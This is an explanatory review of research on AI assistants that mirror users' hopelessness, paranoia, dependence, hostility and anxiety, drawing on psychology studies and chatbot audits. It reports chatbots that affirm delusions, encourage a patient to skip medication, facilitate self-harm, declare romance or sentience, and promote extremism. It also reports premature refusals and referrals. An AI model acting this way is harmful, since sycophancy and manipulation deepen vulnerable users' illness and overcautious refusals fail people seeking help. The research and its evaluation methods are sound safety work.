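The most obvious gap between these studies and an assistant's situation is diagnosis. People could join the worry trial that Critchfield's team drew on only after two interviewers had independently reached the same diagnosis. In most of the reactance studies, researchers measured each patient's resistance directly. An assistant may have only a message like "just answer the question", which could come from someone who resents all advice or from someone in a hurry.

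Consent matters because useful mismatches are often uncomfortable. The people in the attachment trial had volunteered for therapy, but someone who asks an assistant for help with a spreadsheet hasn't. Consent isn't always complete in therapy either. Beutler and colleagues describe Ray, a cocaine user whose lawyer had sent him to treatment and who sat through two sessions in sullen silence. His therapist told him he wasn't yet strong enough to talk about himself and should avoid doing so. Ray disliked being thought weak, so he began to talk. The tactic may have been good for Ray, but an assistant that used it would be manipulating its user.

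When a therapist and client have agreed on a goal, the therapist can weigh the client's immediate comfort against something the client has said they want more. An assistant asked to write a packing list has only that request to guide it. If the user mentions dreading the flight, the assistant can respond kindly, but the user hasn't asked it to treat the dread.

Most of the treatments described here lasted between 14 sessions and a year, and researchers checked at the end whether they had worked. An assistant may talk to the same person every day for years without anyone checking whether its way of replying helps.

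The research on hostility is also hard to apply to the woman who wants to resign at midnight. Henry's team studied hostility between therapist and client, but she is hostile to Mark, not to her assistant. An assistant that mirrored her would be warm towards her and hostile towards Mark, and none of these studies tested a therapist who joined in a client's anger at somebody else. Their results apply more directly to a user who insults the assistant. An assistant may have an advantage over a therapist there because it has no pride to protect, although a model that learned from human arguments may have learned to return insults.

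The finding about reactance is easier to use. An assistant can offer a resistant user two options instead of an instruction, and if it has misjudged them, they can ask which one it recommends. Withholding reassurance from someone because they are labeled clingy in a memory profile is much riskier. If the profile is wrong, a person who needed comfort doesn't get it, and may not ask again.

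## What happens when an assistant matches hopelessness, suspicion or dependence?

Psychiatrists treat severe hopelessness, suspicion and dependence. Hopelessness is a symptom of depression. Suspicion can be a sign of psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality and may have delusions, which are false beliefs they hold despite strong evidence against them. Dependence is common in people with insecure attachment, who fear that others will abandon them.

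Researchers have tested chatbots more thoroughly on these severe problems than on everyday temperament. The most detailed test used simulated patients, because it would be unethical to give suicidal or paranoid people a chatbot that might make them worse.

### 810 conversations with simulated patients

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called SIM-VAIL, in which one model plays a vulnerable user and another grades the chatbot's replies. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania (a state of extreme energy and confidence), obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each also wanted one of six things: agreement with a harmful belief, help with a risky action, reassurance, closeness to the chatbot, help playing down their symptoms, or admiration for an extreme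 state of mind. The 30 resulting users each had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. It was told to stay in character and try to draw out an unsafe reply, but not to ask directly for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. A conversation ended after ten exchanges, or sooner if the chatbot failed. Claude Opus 4.5 then gave each conversation 13 scores from 1 to 10, covering risks such as reinforcing harmful beliefs, encouraging dependence and stigmatizing the user. The main score was for "concerning behaviour" overall.

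To check the automated scores, 27 doctors rated 375 single exchanges. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the automated ones and only 0.41 with each other. The automated judge was therefore about as reliable as another doctor, but the doctors often disagreed about what counts as unsafe. Only ten of them gave a specialty, and none of those ten listed psychiatry. A psychiatrist on the research team scored a third of the full conversations, and those scores matched the automated ones more closely. The doctors rated 80 per cent of the simulated users' messages as broadly plausible or better.

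### Vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops

The study's central idea is that a reply can be supportive for most people and still harm a particular user. Psychological problems often have a maintaining mechanism, a process that keeps them going. In a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, the chatbot's support feeds that mechanism, the user comes back with more of the same, and the chatbot supports that too. These invented examples show how it might happen:

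| User's vulnerability | Reply that could comfort many people | What it may feed in this user |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | "You've had enough. Cancel on them and stay in." | Withdrawal, which leaves fewer chances for a day to go well |
| Psychosis | "Trust your instincts about your neighbours." | The habit of seeing threats in neutral events |
| Insecure attachment | "I'm always here for you." | The need for constant proof that nobody is leaving |

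Chatbots' scores for concerning behaviour were highest with users who had psychosis or mania, intermediate with those who had depression or insecure attachment, and lowest with those who had OCD. Scores were also higher when users sought closeness, help with a risky action or admiration for an extreme state, and lowest when they sought reassurance. The two factors interacted, so users with OCD generally got fairly safe replies, but not when they wanted closeness or help with something risky. A memory profile that listed only the diagnosis would therefore leave out part of what affects the risk.

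As a control, the researchers simulated psychologically healthy adults who wanted the same six things, and these conversations scored significantly lower. This fits the idea of a loop. The chatbots may have behaved worse with vulnerable users, but they may also have behaved similarly with both groups, and the judge may have considered the same behaviour more dangerous for someone who was ill.

Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. The test probably exaggerates this rise, because the simulated user kept trying to make the chatbot fail. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, and in others the chatbot recovered after a bad reply.

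The team also tested how much a single message matters by replacing the first reply to score 7 or more in each conversation with a safer version and continuing from there. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than in a matching conversation that kept the original. The difference was only about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, but it didn't fade significantly over the next five exchanges. Making the user's previous message calmer had a much stronger effect on the chatbot's next reply, which suggests that the chatbots were largely following the user's lead.

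SIM-VAIL measures what chatbots write but doesn't track what happens to patients. It also tested the models without the memory and safety features of consumer products, so it can't show whether a memory profile makes the loops worse. Two of the researchers work or consult for Microsoft, which sells a competing chatbot and paid for the doctors' ratings.

The nine models' average scores ranged from 1.02 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost the minimum, to a much higher score for Grok 4. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones, except in Grok's case. All nine models now have successors, so the scores are out of date as a guide to current products, but the mechanisms behind them are drawn from decades of research on people.

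### Hopelessness and the wish for confirmation

Most people like praise, but someone with a low opinion of themselves may also distrust it. The psychologist William Swann's self-verification theory holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is unflattering. *The Trouble with Change* (Swann, 1997) explains that people use their view of themselves to predict how others will treat them. Praise that contradicts this view is pleasant, but also suggests that they have misunderstood something basic.

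Giesler, Josephs and Swann (1996), in *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression*, tested self-verification theory on people whose depression an interviewer had confirmed. Participants believed that two graduate students had each written a profile of their personality, and that there was time to read only one. Summaries showed that one profile was favourable and the other unfavourable. Among the depressed people, 82 per cent chose the unfavourable profile, compared with 64 per cent of people with low self-esteem who weren't depressed and 25 per cent of people with high self-esteem.

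The depressed participants didn't necessarily enjoy criticism. Giesler and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people with negative views of themselves felt sad after unfavourable feedback and happy after favourable feedback, but still asked for more of the unfavourable kind. One participant in another study liked the favourable evaluation but chose the critic, explaining that the critic "seems to know more about me".

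The psychologist James Coyne had a different explanation for why depressed people end up with partners and friends who think badly of them. He argued that depressed people badly want reassurance and ask for it so often that others lose patience and reject them. His account and Swann's could both be true of the same person. An assistant doesn't lose patience, so it could spare a user the rejection Coyne describes, but it could also confirm the user's low opinion of themselves for as long as they wanted, which is the danger in Swann's account.

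People also consider a critic more perceptive when the criticism matches their own view. A user who writes "I've wasted my whole life" might therefore think an assistant is more insightful if it agrees. But Giesler and colleagues measured which feedback people chose, not whether reading it made their depression worse.

An assistant can worsen a user's hopelessness by dwelling on their problems with them, even if it never agrees that they are worthless. In 2002, the psychologist Amanda Rose described *co-rumination*, in which friends repeatedly discuss the same problems, speculate about their causes and dwell on bad feelings. Children and teenagers who did this more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Rose and colleagues later followed 813 young people for six months and found that co-rumination predicted closer friendships for both sexes, but also increases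 in depression and anxiety in girls.

*Sad as a Matter of Evidence* suggests a link between this kind of dwelling on problems and self-verification. It argues that going over painful memories may reward depressed people by confirming what they already believe about themselves. Some of the evidence for this link is indirect, such as studies of why depressed people listen to sad music.

Rose studied friends, who both have problems to discuss, whereas a conversation with an assistant stays focused on the user. An assistant that asks "What else makes you feel like a failure?" is showing interest, but twenty such questions can keep the user listing failures all evening.

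Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the user's pain in 66 per cent of these cases, but discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56 per cent. In about 10 per cent, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Because the study included only people who reported harm, these figures are weak evidence of how chatbots usually respond.

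### When cheerfulness drives people away

Relentless optimism also has risks. Swann cites research in which people became anxious when they received feedback that contradicted their view of themselves and was hard to dismiss. In other studies, married people were less intimate with spouses who thought more highly of them than they thought of themselves. A user who feels hopeless and reads "You have so much to offer!" might conclude that the assistant hasn't understood, and stop talking to it. Nobody seems to have tested this with assistants, but it is a reasonable inference from how people react to each other.

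Some evidence suggests that confirming a person's negative view of themselves can help if it comes from someone who accepts them. In a 1992 study by Stephen Finn and Mary Tonsager, people awaiting therapy built a warm relationship with a clinician, who then gave them feedback that matched how they saw themselves. Some of the feedback was harsh, such as that they were depressed and angry. Two weeks later, they had higher self-esteem and were functioning better than people who had received no feedback.

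This is the best argument for at least partly matching the judgement of a user who feels hopeless. But the comparison group got no feedback, so the study doesn't show that confirming feedback works better than kinder feedback. The clinicians also had test results, whereas an assistant that tells a user "Yes, you've let everyone down" is usually repeating the user's claim. An assistant can also agree that someone has missed three deadlines without agreeing that they will never finish anything.

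Swann describes a technique in which a therapist exaggerates a client's self-image so that the client will argue against it. The therapist might call an unassertive client a complete doormat, for example. An assistant that exaggerated a user's hopelessness might occasionally provoke the same resistance, but the risk that a suicidal user would agree is far too high.

### Suspicion and the appearance of a second opinion

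Suspicion is hard for an assistant to judge because some of it is justified. Companies track people online, and some colleagues talk behind each other's backs.

Suppose a man notices that two neighbours have bought the same car and asks an assistant whether they could be watching him. If the assistant explains how surveillance teams coordinate their vehicles, he may take the answer as independent support for his theory, even though the assistant's only information about the neighbours came from him. He may then look for more signs and bring those to the assistant too. When his sister says that it's a popular car, he can answer her with what looks like an expert's opinion.

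*The Parallel Consultation* describes a proposed "amplification spiral", in which a chatbot's sycophancy, personalized replies and use of language similar to the user's combine to develop a delusion rather than just fail to correct it. *KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025) retells a *Wall Street Journal* report of an apparent example, a 56-year-old man in Connecticut whose use of ChatGPT was unremarkable at first but became increasingly delusional over several months. When he told ChatGPT that he felt watched, it replied that he was right to feel that way.

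*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. His medication seemed to have little effect. A support worker then learned that he was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. He improved over about three months after switching to a long-acting injection and cutting down on the chatbot. Because both changes happened together, the case can't show how much the chatbot had contributed.

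In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a medical centre in Tennessee. They found 28 people with psychosis whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened it. The chatbot mainly amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them, and it seemed to trigger new symptoms in only 3 previously healthy people. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, which suggests that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness.

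The true number is probably higher, since the search could find only people whose clinicians had written about their use of AI. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) reports OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure shows how many people could be affected if agreement makes delusions worse, but it doesn't measure how many people chatbots have harmed, because it includes people who would have been ill anyway.

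Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages to the 19 harmed users, and signs of delusion in more than 45 per cent of all messages in those chats. The two occurred together, but without a comparison group the study cannot show that the sycophancy caused the delusions.

### Thirty days of growing suspicion

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same script of 30 messages, one for each simulated day. The user first mentions stress at work and asks, sensibly, whether companies track people's data. He later suspects that someone is deliberately choosing what he sees online, and then that the same influence has reached his friends, colleagues and family. Four psychology students judged when each model began to treat his messages as signs of a possible mental health problem.

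Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never recognised the problem consistently enough to count. Their replies were also closest in meaning to the user's messages on an automated measure, but that measure can't distinguish agreement from disagreement, because a reply that rejects a theory also has to discuss it. Two versions of GPT-5.1 recognised the problem but never suggested taking a break from the chatbot, even though the user's suspicions had come to include AI.

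Claude Haiku 4.5 made the opposite mistake. When the user said on the third day that he had slept badly and kept thinking about being watched, it treated this as a clinical problem and advised him to stop using the chatbot and seek professional help. Sterna and colleagues consider this premature, because someone with mild, possibly temporary experiences may first need reassurance that they are common and help checking the evidence. Someone who already suspects that others are hiding things could easily take an abrupt referral as further proof.

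The user's messages were the same whatever the model replied, so the study can't show which response would have helped him. A real person might have calmed down, argued or left partway through.

Several researchers have tried to make models less agreeable towards delusions. *AI Psychosis* (2026) scored how much delusion-related language a user was producing and adjusted the AI's replies accordingly, which substantially slowed the growth of such language. But the study measured the wording of conversations, and people can stop mentioning a belief without giving it up.

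Telling an assistant to be honest may work only briefly. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) describes small, informal tests, mostly on Claude Haiku 5.5, in which Luthra told models to "be honest" partway through a conversation with a simulated user. The models pushed back, but within a few turns they were affirming the user's claims again. They could criticize the same claims when shown them outside the conversation, so they didn't lack the knowledge. Luthra suspects that a model's own earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction, but hasn't tested this.

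Long conversations don't always make models worse. 404 Media describes a test of five models in which the two safest, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, responded more cautiously the longer a delusional conversation went on. Developers can therefore reduce this decline, although caution alone may not help if it makes the user leave.

The clinicians treating the 19-year-old tried to avoid both mistakes. They asked about his relationship with Noah and told him that its advice to stop his medication had put his health at risk, but they didn't debate whether Noah was right. This let them disagree about a specific action without first having to persuade him that his beliefs were wrong.

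### Dependence on a partner who is always available

Someone who fears abandonment may take a slow reply to mean that a friend is losing interest. They ask whether everything is all right, feel better when the friend says yes, and worry again the next time the friend is slow to reply. The relief makes them more likely to ask again, and because they always ask, they never find out that the friend would have replied anyway.

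Friends usually limit this cycle because they have jobs, need sleep and sometimes get annoyed. An assistant can answer within seconds at any hour. In *Unsupervised AI chatbot use may unintentionally reinforce psychiatric symptoms*, Dolan (2026) reports that the clinical psychologist Javad Abbasi Jondani argues this constantly available comfort can keep people dependent and draw them away from less predictable human relationships. The argument is theoretical and based partly on chats Abbasi Jondani had with AI systems while imagining various psychological difficulties.

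An assistant's constant availability may also make friends seem worse by comparison. A two-hour wait for a friend's reply can feel longer to someone who has just had forty instant replies from an assistant.

One former patient's account fits this explanation. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who became manic after taking several drugs and talked at length with ChatGPT. He later wrote that the conversation was "never-ending because the computer can always reply", and that he grew attached and began ignoring his family, friends and doctors. The drugs were the more likely cause of his illness, but they don't fully explain why he trusted the chatbot over everyone else.

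An assistant mirrors dependence most directly when it returns the user's attachment. In the chats that Moore and colleagues analysed, 15 of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. After a user did so, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest within its next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. People who are falling in love talk longer anyway, so this doesn't prove that the chatbot's declarations prolonged the conversations. But a developer who rewarded long conversations would also reward those declarations.

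Evidence from ordinary users is more reassuring. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence on AI didn't predict worse mental health. If that result is right, dependence may be mainly a sign that someone is already struggling. Most other studies in the review measured people only once, so they can't show whether dependence or poor mental health came first. The result from the Chinese study is an average across many young people, and it doesn't compare assistants that return a user's affection with assistants that don't.

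Refusing to match dependence is also risky, because these users fear distance. In Sterna and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 advised the user to step away from the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days, and Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on the last day. Someone who fears abandonment might take either as the rejection they expected and turn to a more affectionate chatbot, though no study has tested this. In Zilcha-Mano and colleagues' trial, challenge helped people with high attachment anxiety, but it came from therapists who also supported them and kept seeing them.

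The treatment plan for the 19-year-old who relied on Noah let him keep using the chatbot. He agreed to delete his chat history, turn off its memory and use it only for brief, supervised tasks. He also joined an in-person group for people with social anxiety so that he had somewhere else to go for support.

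## What happens when an assistant matches hostility?

Most people who lose their temper while talking to an assistant aren't ill. They may be angry at the assistant, at someone they describe to it, or at a whole group of people, such as migrants or women. The risks of matching their anger depend on its target, because an assistant that returns anger directed at it becomes the user's opponent, while one that joins in anger at a colleague or a group becomes the user's ally.

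### Insults aimed at the assistant

People tend to answer hostility with hostility, and language models have learned from many human arguments. Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, tested whether ChatGPT does the same. They gave ChatGPT 4.0 five real arguments over parking spaces from YouTube videos, one turn at a time. At each turn, they asked for the most plausible response from one speaker to another, then compared it with what the person had really said.

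Each turn received an impoliteness score, adjusted for length. A stock insulting phrase added two points, an insulting word added one, and the word "you" added one. "You idiot" therefore scores four before the adjustment.

Overall, ChatGPT was about half a point per turn less impolite than the people, largely because it swore less. But its replies got ruder by about one point every 15 turns as the arguments went on, and eventually included insults and a threat to scratch someone's car. Sometimes it was ruder than the person it was standing in for. One woman had joined an argument by saying "Excuse me" and asking a driver to move, while ChatGPT's version of her began "Jesus, get a grip".

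ChatGPT also used sarcasm and other implied insults more often than the people did, in 27 per cent of its turns compared with 9 per cent of theirs. The impoliteness score leaves these out, so it probably understates how impolite ChatGPT was. Sarcasm resembles the indirect hostility that Henry's team heard in unsuccessful therapy.

This is weak evidence about how ChatGPT treats a user who insults it. Tantucci and Culpeper asked it to predict what a furious stranger in a car park would say, and an accurate prediction had to be rude. Arguments like these usually get ruder as they go on, so a model that followed the speakers would get ruder too. The model they tested is also several generations old. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* says that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge", which is more than the study shows.

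Tantucci and Culpeper cite a closer test by Quan and Chen, in which ChatGPT 4.0's responses to rude prompts were less engaged than its responses to polite ones, but not rude. If assistants do this in ordinary use, an irritable user might get less help even when the assistant stays polite.

An assistant gains nothing by returning an insult, but it can still match the user's brevity. Someone who writes "That's the wrong file AGAIN, you useless thing" is angry about a repeated mistake and wants the right file. The reply "Wrong file, sorry. Here's the March one" is as short as the complaint and deals with it. A long apology would make the user read more before getting the file.

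### Taking the user's side against someone else

Cheng and colleagues measured how readily 11 models accept a user's one-sided account of events. They first compared the models' replies to 3,027 requests for personal advice with replies from professional columnists or Reddit users whose answers were highly upvoted.

Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did, a figure that is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. Among replies that took a clear position on these requests, people endorsed the user's actions 39 per cent of the time, while the models' average works out at about 87 per cent, more than twice the human rate.

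Most replies took no clear position, and these percentages exclude them. Across all replies, the models still explicitly endorsed the user about twice as often as people did (about 25 per cent against 12 per cent), but the typical reply was much less one-sided than the 87 per cent figure suggests.

The team also used 2,000 conflicts from "Am I the Asshole?" in which the forum had blamed the person asking. The models' replies sided with that person in 51 per cent of cases. A third collection contained thousands of statements about harmful behaviour, such as lying, petty revenge or cruelty to a partner. Of the replies that took a clear position, 47 per cent endorsed the behaviour, with rates ranging from 22 per cent for Qwen to 71 per cent for DeepSeek.

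In one of these statements, the user planned to make a man wait for a video call without telling him why. Gemini called this passive-aggressive and warned that it would probably damage the relationship, while GPT-5 called it a boundary and offered ways to word it. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

### What agreement does to the user

The three experiments in the same paper tested how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute, such as a mother who called her sister delusional for asking her teenage daughter to make dinner. They then read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model was instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified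 or unjustified, and to be polite and empathetic in both cases.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on seven-point scales, when the reply took their side.

| Experiment by Cheng and colleagues | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
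| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew more about them and already had firm opinions. People in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. They apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of messages after a critical reply, but in 50 per cent after a supportive one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although the recipients were fictional.

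Every reply in the experiments either supported or criticised the user, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from agreement making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them humbler. Cheng and colleagues considered including neutral replies, but found that people often interpreted them as agreement. So an assistant that avoids the question of who was right may seem to be taking the user's side. Saying "I can't tell from here what Mark was up to" is safer than saying nothing about him, because it makes the uncertainty explicit.

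The supportive version of GPT-4o was as polite as the critical one, so an assistant can do this kind of harm by matching a user's judgement without matching their anger. The first experiment found no significant difference between warm, informal replies and machine-like ones in how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that an assistant can match a user's casual style without making them more stubborn, and that a cooler style won't fix a one-sided judgement. However, the experiment did not test an outraged style, which might have made things worse.

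The effect may have occurred because the supportive version rarely brought up the other person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues report that it did so in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies.

### Hostile attribution bias

Leaving out the other person's point of view is especially risky for people who already tend to assume the worst. Hostile attribution bias is the habit of interpreting ambiguous acts as intended to harm. Someone with this bias may decide that a colleague who walked past without saying hello meant to snub them.

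In 1980, the psychologist Kenneth Dodge studied how schoolboys reacted to learning that another boy had spoiled a puzzle they were working on. Aggressive and non-aggressive boys both retaliated when the other boy had clearly meant to do it, and both held back when he had clearly been trying to help. When his intention was unclear, only the aggressive boys reacted as though he had done it on purpose.

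The bias can reinforce itself. Someone who thinks a colleague snubbed them is cold to the colleague the next day. The colleague, who had only been distracted, is cold in return, which looks like proof of the snub. In 2002, Bram Orobio de Castro and colleagues combined 41 studies of children and found a correlation of about 0.17 between hostile attributions and aggression. The link is real but modest, and many aggressive people don't have a strong bias.

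There is also some evidence that changing the interpretation changes the behaviour. In 1993, Cynthia Hudley and Sandra Graham reported on a school programme that taught aggressive boys to look for signs that someone had acted by accident. Afterwards, the boys were less likely to assume hostile intent, and their teachers rated them as less aggressive.

An assistant that sides with the user does the reverse. If it tells the woman who wants to resign at midnight that Mark stole her analysis, its agreement seems like a second opinion, as it did to the man who suspected his neighbours. In the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Once she is sure about Mark, she also has less reason to ask him what happened, and asking him might show her that she was wrong.

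The assistant can avoid this without defending Mark. It could ask whether her name was on the slides, or whether he knew she wanted to present the work herself. The answer will strengthen her case if he removed her name, but may weaken it if the director's office put the slides together.

### Does venting help?

*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Activities that calm the body, such as deep breathing and meditation, reduced anger and aggression by an average of 0.63 standard deviations, a substantial effect. Activities that excite the body, such as hitting a bag or jogging, had little or no effect, according to *It Might Be Time to Rethink How We Handle Anger*. These findings count against a common defence of joining in with a hostile user, which is that anger builds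 up and people need to let it out.

That article concludes that venting doesn't help at all, but complaining to a sympathetic listener, unlike hitting a bag, can make someone feel understood or help them work out what to do.

An earlier experiment, which Brad Bushman reported in 2002, is more relevant to conversation. Students received insulting comments about an essay. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them, some hit it while thinking about getting fit, and some sat quietly. The students who had thought about the person were the angriest afterwards, and the most aggressive when given a chance to retaliate.

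This suggests that dwelling on the offender does more harm than the physical effort. An assistant that replies "Again?! In front of the director?" keeps the user's attention on Mark, much as those students kept theirs on their critic. This is an inference, since Bushman's students had no one to talk to. A listener might do some good by hearing the story first and then asking what the user wants to happen next.

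The evidence for calming activities doesn't mean that an assistant should tell angry users to breathe deeply. A user complaining about Mark hasn't asked for help with their anger and may hear the suggestion as criticism.

### Hostility towards a group

Hatred of migrants or women is harder to check against the facts than anger at a colleague. Someone angry at a colleague can at least ask them what happened, but no single conversation could settle whether someone is right about millions of people they have never met.

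In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) tested how AI systems respond to users with antisemitic, misogynistic or anti-migrant grievances. Their team at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, posed as users who were only curious about extremist ideas, already believed them or wanted to act on them. The team sent 1,800 messages to ten systems, in conversations of up to ten turns, and rated each reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

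Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, produced 162 high-risk replies out of 180. It actively encouraged extremism in 97 per cent of its replies to users who were only curious, compared with 60 per cent for those who were already convinced. If it had been mirroring its users, it would have been milder with the curious ones than with the convinced ones.

About one reply in 30 from the nine mainstream systems was high-risk. These replies usually confirmed a conspiracy theory or pointed the user towards political action or like-minded groups, and did not call for violence.

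The companion apps Nomi and Replika came closest to mirroring. They accepted the user's view without challenge in 49 and 42 per cent of replies, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. Nomi's average risk score rose by 1.5 points between the first turn and the tenth. In some conversations, it rejected an extremist idea at first but adopted it by the end. Claude's average score didn't rise, so this drift isn't inevitable.

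The comparison isn't entirely fair to the companion apps, because the researchers had set them up as loyal, edgy and judgement-free friends. The researchers also pressed harder when a system seemed to be giving in, which may have exaggerated the rise in risk. Because the users were researchers, the study can't show whether such conversations radicalise anyone.

Dukić and colleagues recorded whether each reply validated the user's emotions and whether it accepted the user's claims. Emotional validation appeared in 39 per cent of the replies that offered counterarguments, but in only 4 per cent of those that actively encouraged extremism. ChatGPT validated users' emotions in 43 per cent of its replies and produced no high-risk ones. Nomi did so in only 16 per cent and produced 22 high-risk replies, the most of any mainstream system. These results show that an assistant can acknowledge a feeling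 without accepting the belief that comes with it, but they cover too few systems to show that validating emotions makes replies safer.

Suppose a man writes that he learned by email that he had lost his warehouse job after eleven years, and that migrants are being brought in to replace people like him. An assistant can agree that the loss is serious and that an email was a rotten way to tell him. It can also discuss whether the company hired cheaper workers, which may be true. It shouldn't accept that someone is bringing migrants in to replace him, or help him write a post blaming migrants.

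Avoiding the subject isn't much better. When a researcher accused Jews who were silent about the war in Gaza of complicity in crimes, Replika thanked the researcher for a pair of jeans. The reply didn't endorse the accusation, but it gave a user no reason to reconsider it.

### Justified anger, abuse and bluntness

An assistant that treats all anger as a problem to reduce will fail people who have good reason to be angry. Anger can lead someone to complain, leave a bad job or stand up for a friend. Kjærvik and Bushman looked for activities that reduce anger, which makes sense in anger management. But a tenant whose landlord has kept her deposit without giving a reason may be worse off if she calms down and lets the money go. An assistant can match her determination by writing a firm letter with a deadline. If the facts she gives show that the landlord broke the rules, the assistant should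 say so.

The case for taking the user's side is strongest when the user is a victim of abuse. Many victims already blame themselves, and an assistant that asks a frightened woman to consider her partner's perspective may give her another reason to stay. The psychologist Sarah Ullman and others have found that survivors of sexual assault who are blamed or disbelieved when they tell someone tend to have more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. These studies are mostly correlational, but they are a good reason not to respond to every accusation with doubt.

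The experiments on sycophancy don't contradict this. Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts for the live chats and avoided clear-cut ones such as physical abuse. Their critical version of GPT-4o, which treated whatever the user had done as unjustified, would give terrible advice to someone whose partner hits them.

Abusive people sometimes describe themselves as the victim, and an assistant can't reliably tell the difference from one account. But it can judge the behaviour described without judging the whole relationship. "If he reads your messages and keeps your bank card, that's controlling, and you don't have to accept it" is true whoever is asking, and it shows a victim that the assistant is on her side. The assistant should be more careful about helping her act, because confronting or leaving a violent partner can increase the danger. Helping her reach a domestic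 abuse service that can plan with her is safer than helping her send a furious message straight away.

An assistant can match bluntness without this caution. In one of the arguments that Tantucci and Culpeper analysed, a woman swore at a man and told him to stop taking pictures, and he answered "No". Her demand scored 2.5 for impoliteness and his refusal scored −1.3, because it was short and contained no insult. A user who writes "Wrong. Shorter." may be busy, writing in a second language or simply tired of padding. The assistant can be just as blunt and reply "Fixed. 80 words." If it mistakes the user's bluntness for anger and tries to soothe them, it will produce exactly the kind of reply they were complaining about.

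## What happens when an assistant matches anxiety?

An anxious user may be asking for the same soothing reply that irritates a blunt user who only wanted a shorter answer. An assistant can therefore feed a user's anxiety by giving the reassurance they ask for, even in a calm tone.

Suppose a man is dreading a presentation on Thursday and asks his assistant to write an email saying he's ill. One reply might begin, "Oh no, all those people! What if they ask about the budget?" Another might be, "Of course. Here's a short note to your manager. Rest up." The first sounds anxious and gives him a new worry. The second sounds relaxed but helps him avoid the presentation, so he never finds out whether he could have done it. The first reply mirrors two of the four layers, his emotion and judgement, while the second mirrors another, his action. A test that scored only tone would rate the second reply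 as safer.

There is little evidence on how an anxious tone affects people. Anxious people liked an anxious chatbot more than calmer people did, but nobody measured whether the chatbot made them more anxious. Psychologists know much more about avoidance and reassurance, because both are central to how they explain and treat anxiety.

*Should A Chatbot Ever Refuse To Reassure You*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure, gives an informal example. One of the hosts, an emergency doctor, told Gemini that she was nervous about germs. It gave sensible advice about when to wash her hands and warned her not to overdo it. When she said she was unsure about taking the subway to a show, it pointed out that staying at home had a downside too. But when she said she didn't think she should go at all, it told her it was fine to change her mind and suggested something closer to home. This was only one conversation,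 and there is nothing wrong with skipping a show, but that last reply would be harmful to someone with a serious fear of germs.

### The reassurance cycle

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted thoughts that keep coming back (obsessions) and do things to relieve the distress (compulsions), such as washing or checking. Asking for reassurance can also be a compulsion. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) describes it as recruiting another mind to confirm that no harm has happened, that none will happen or that it wouldn't be the person's fault. People with anxiety disorders and people who fear abandonment also seek reassurance.

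The cycle has five steps:

1. **Doubt.** On the train to work, a woman wonders whether she left the stove on.
2. **Question.** She texts her husband, who is at home.
3. **Relief.** He replies that it's off, and her fear drops at once.
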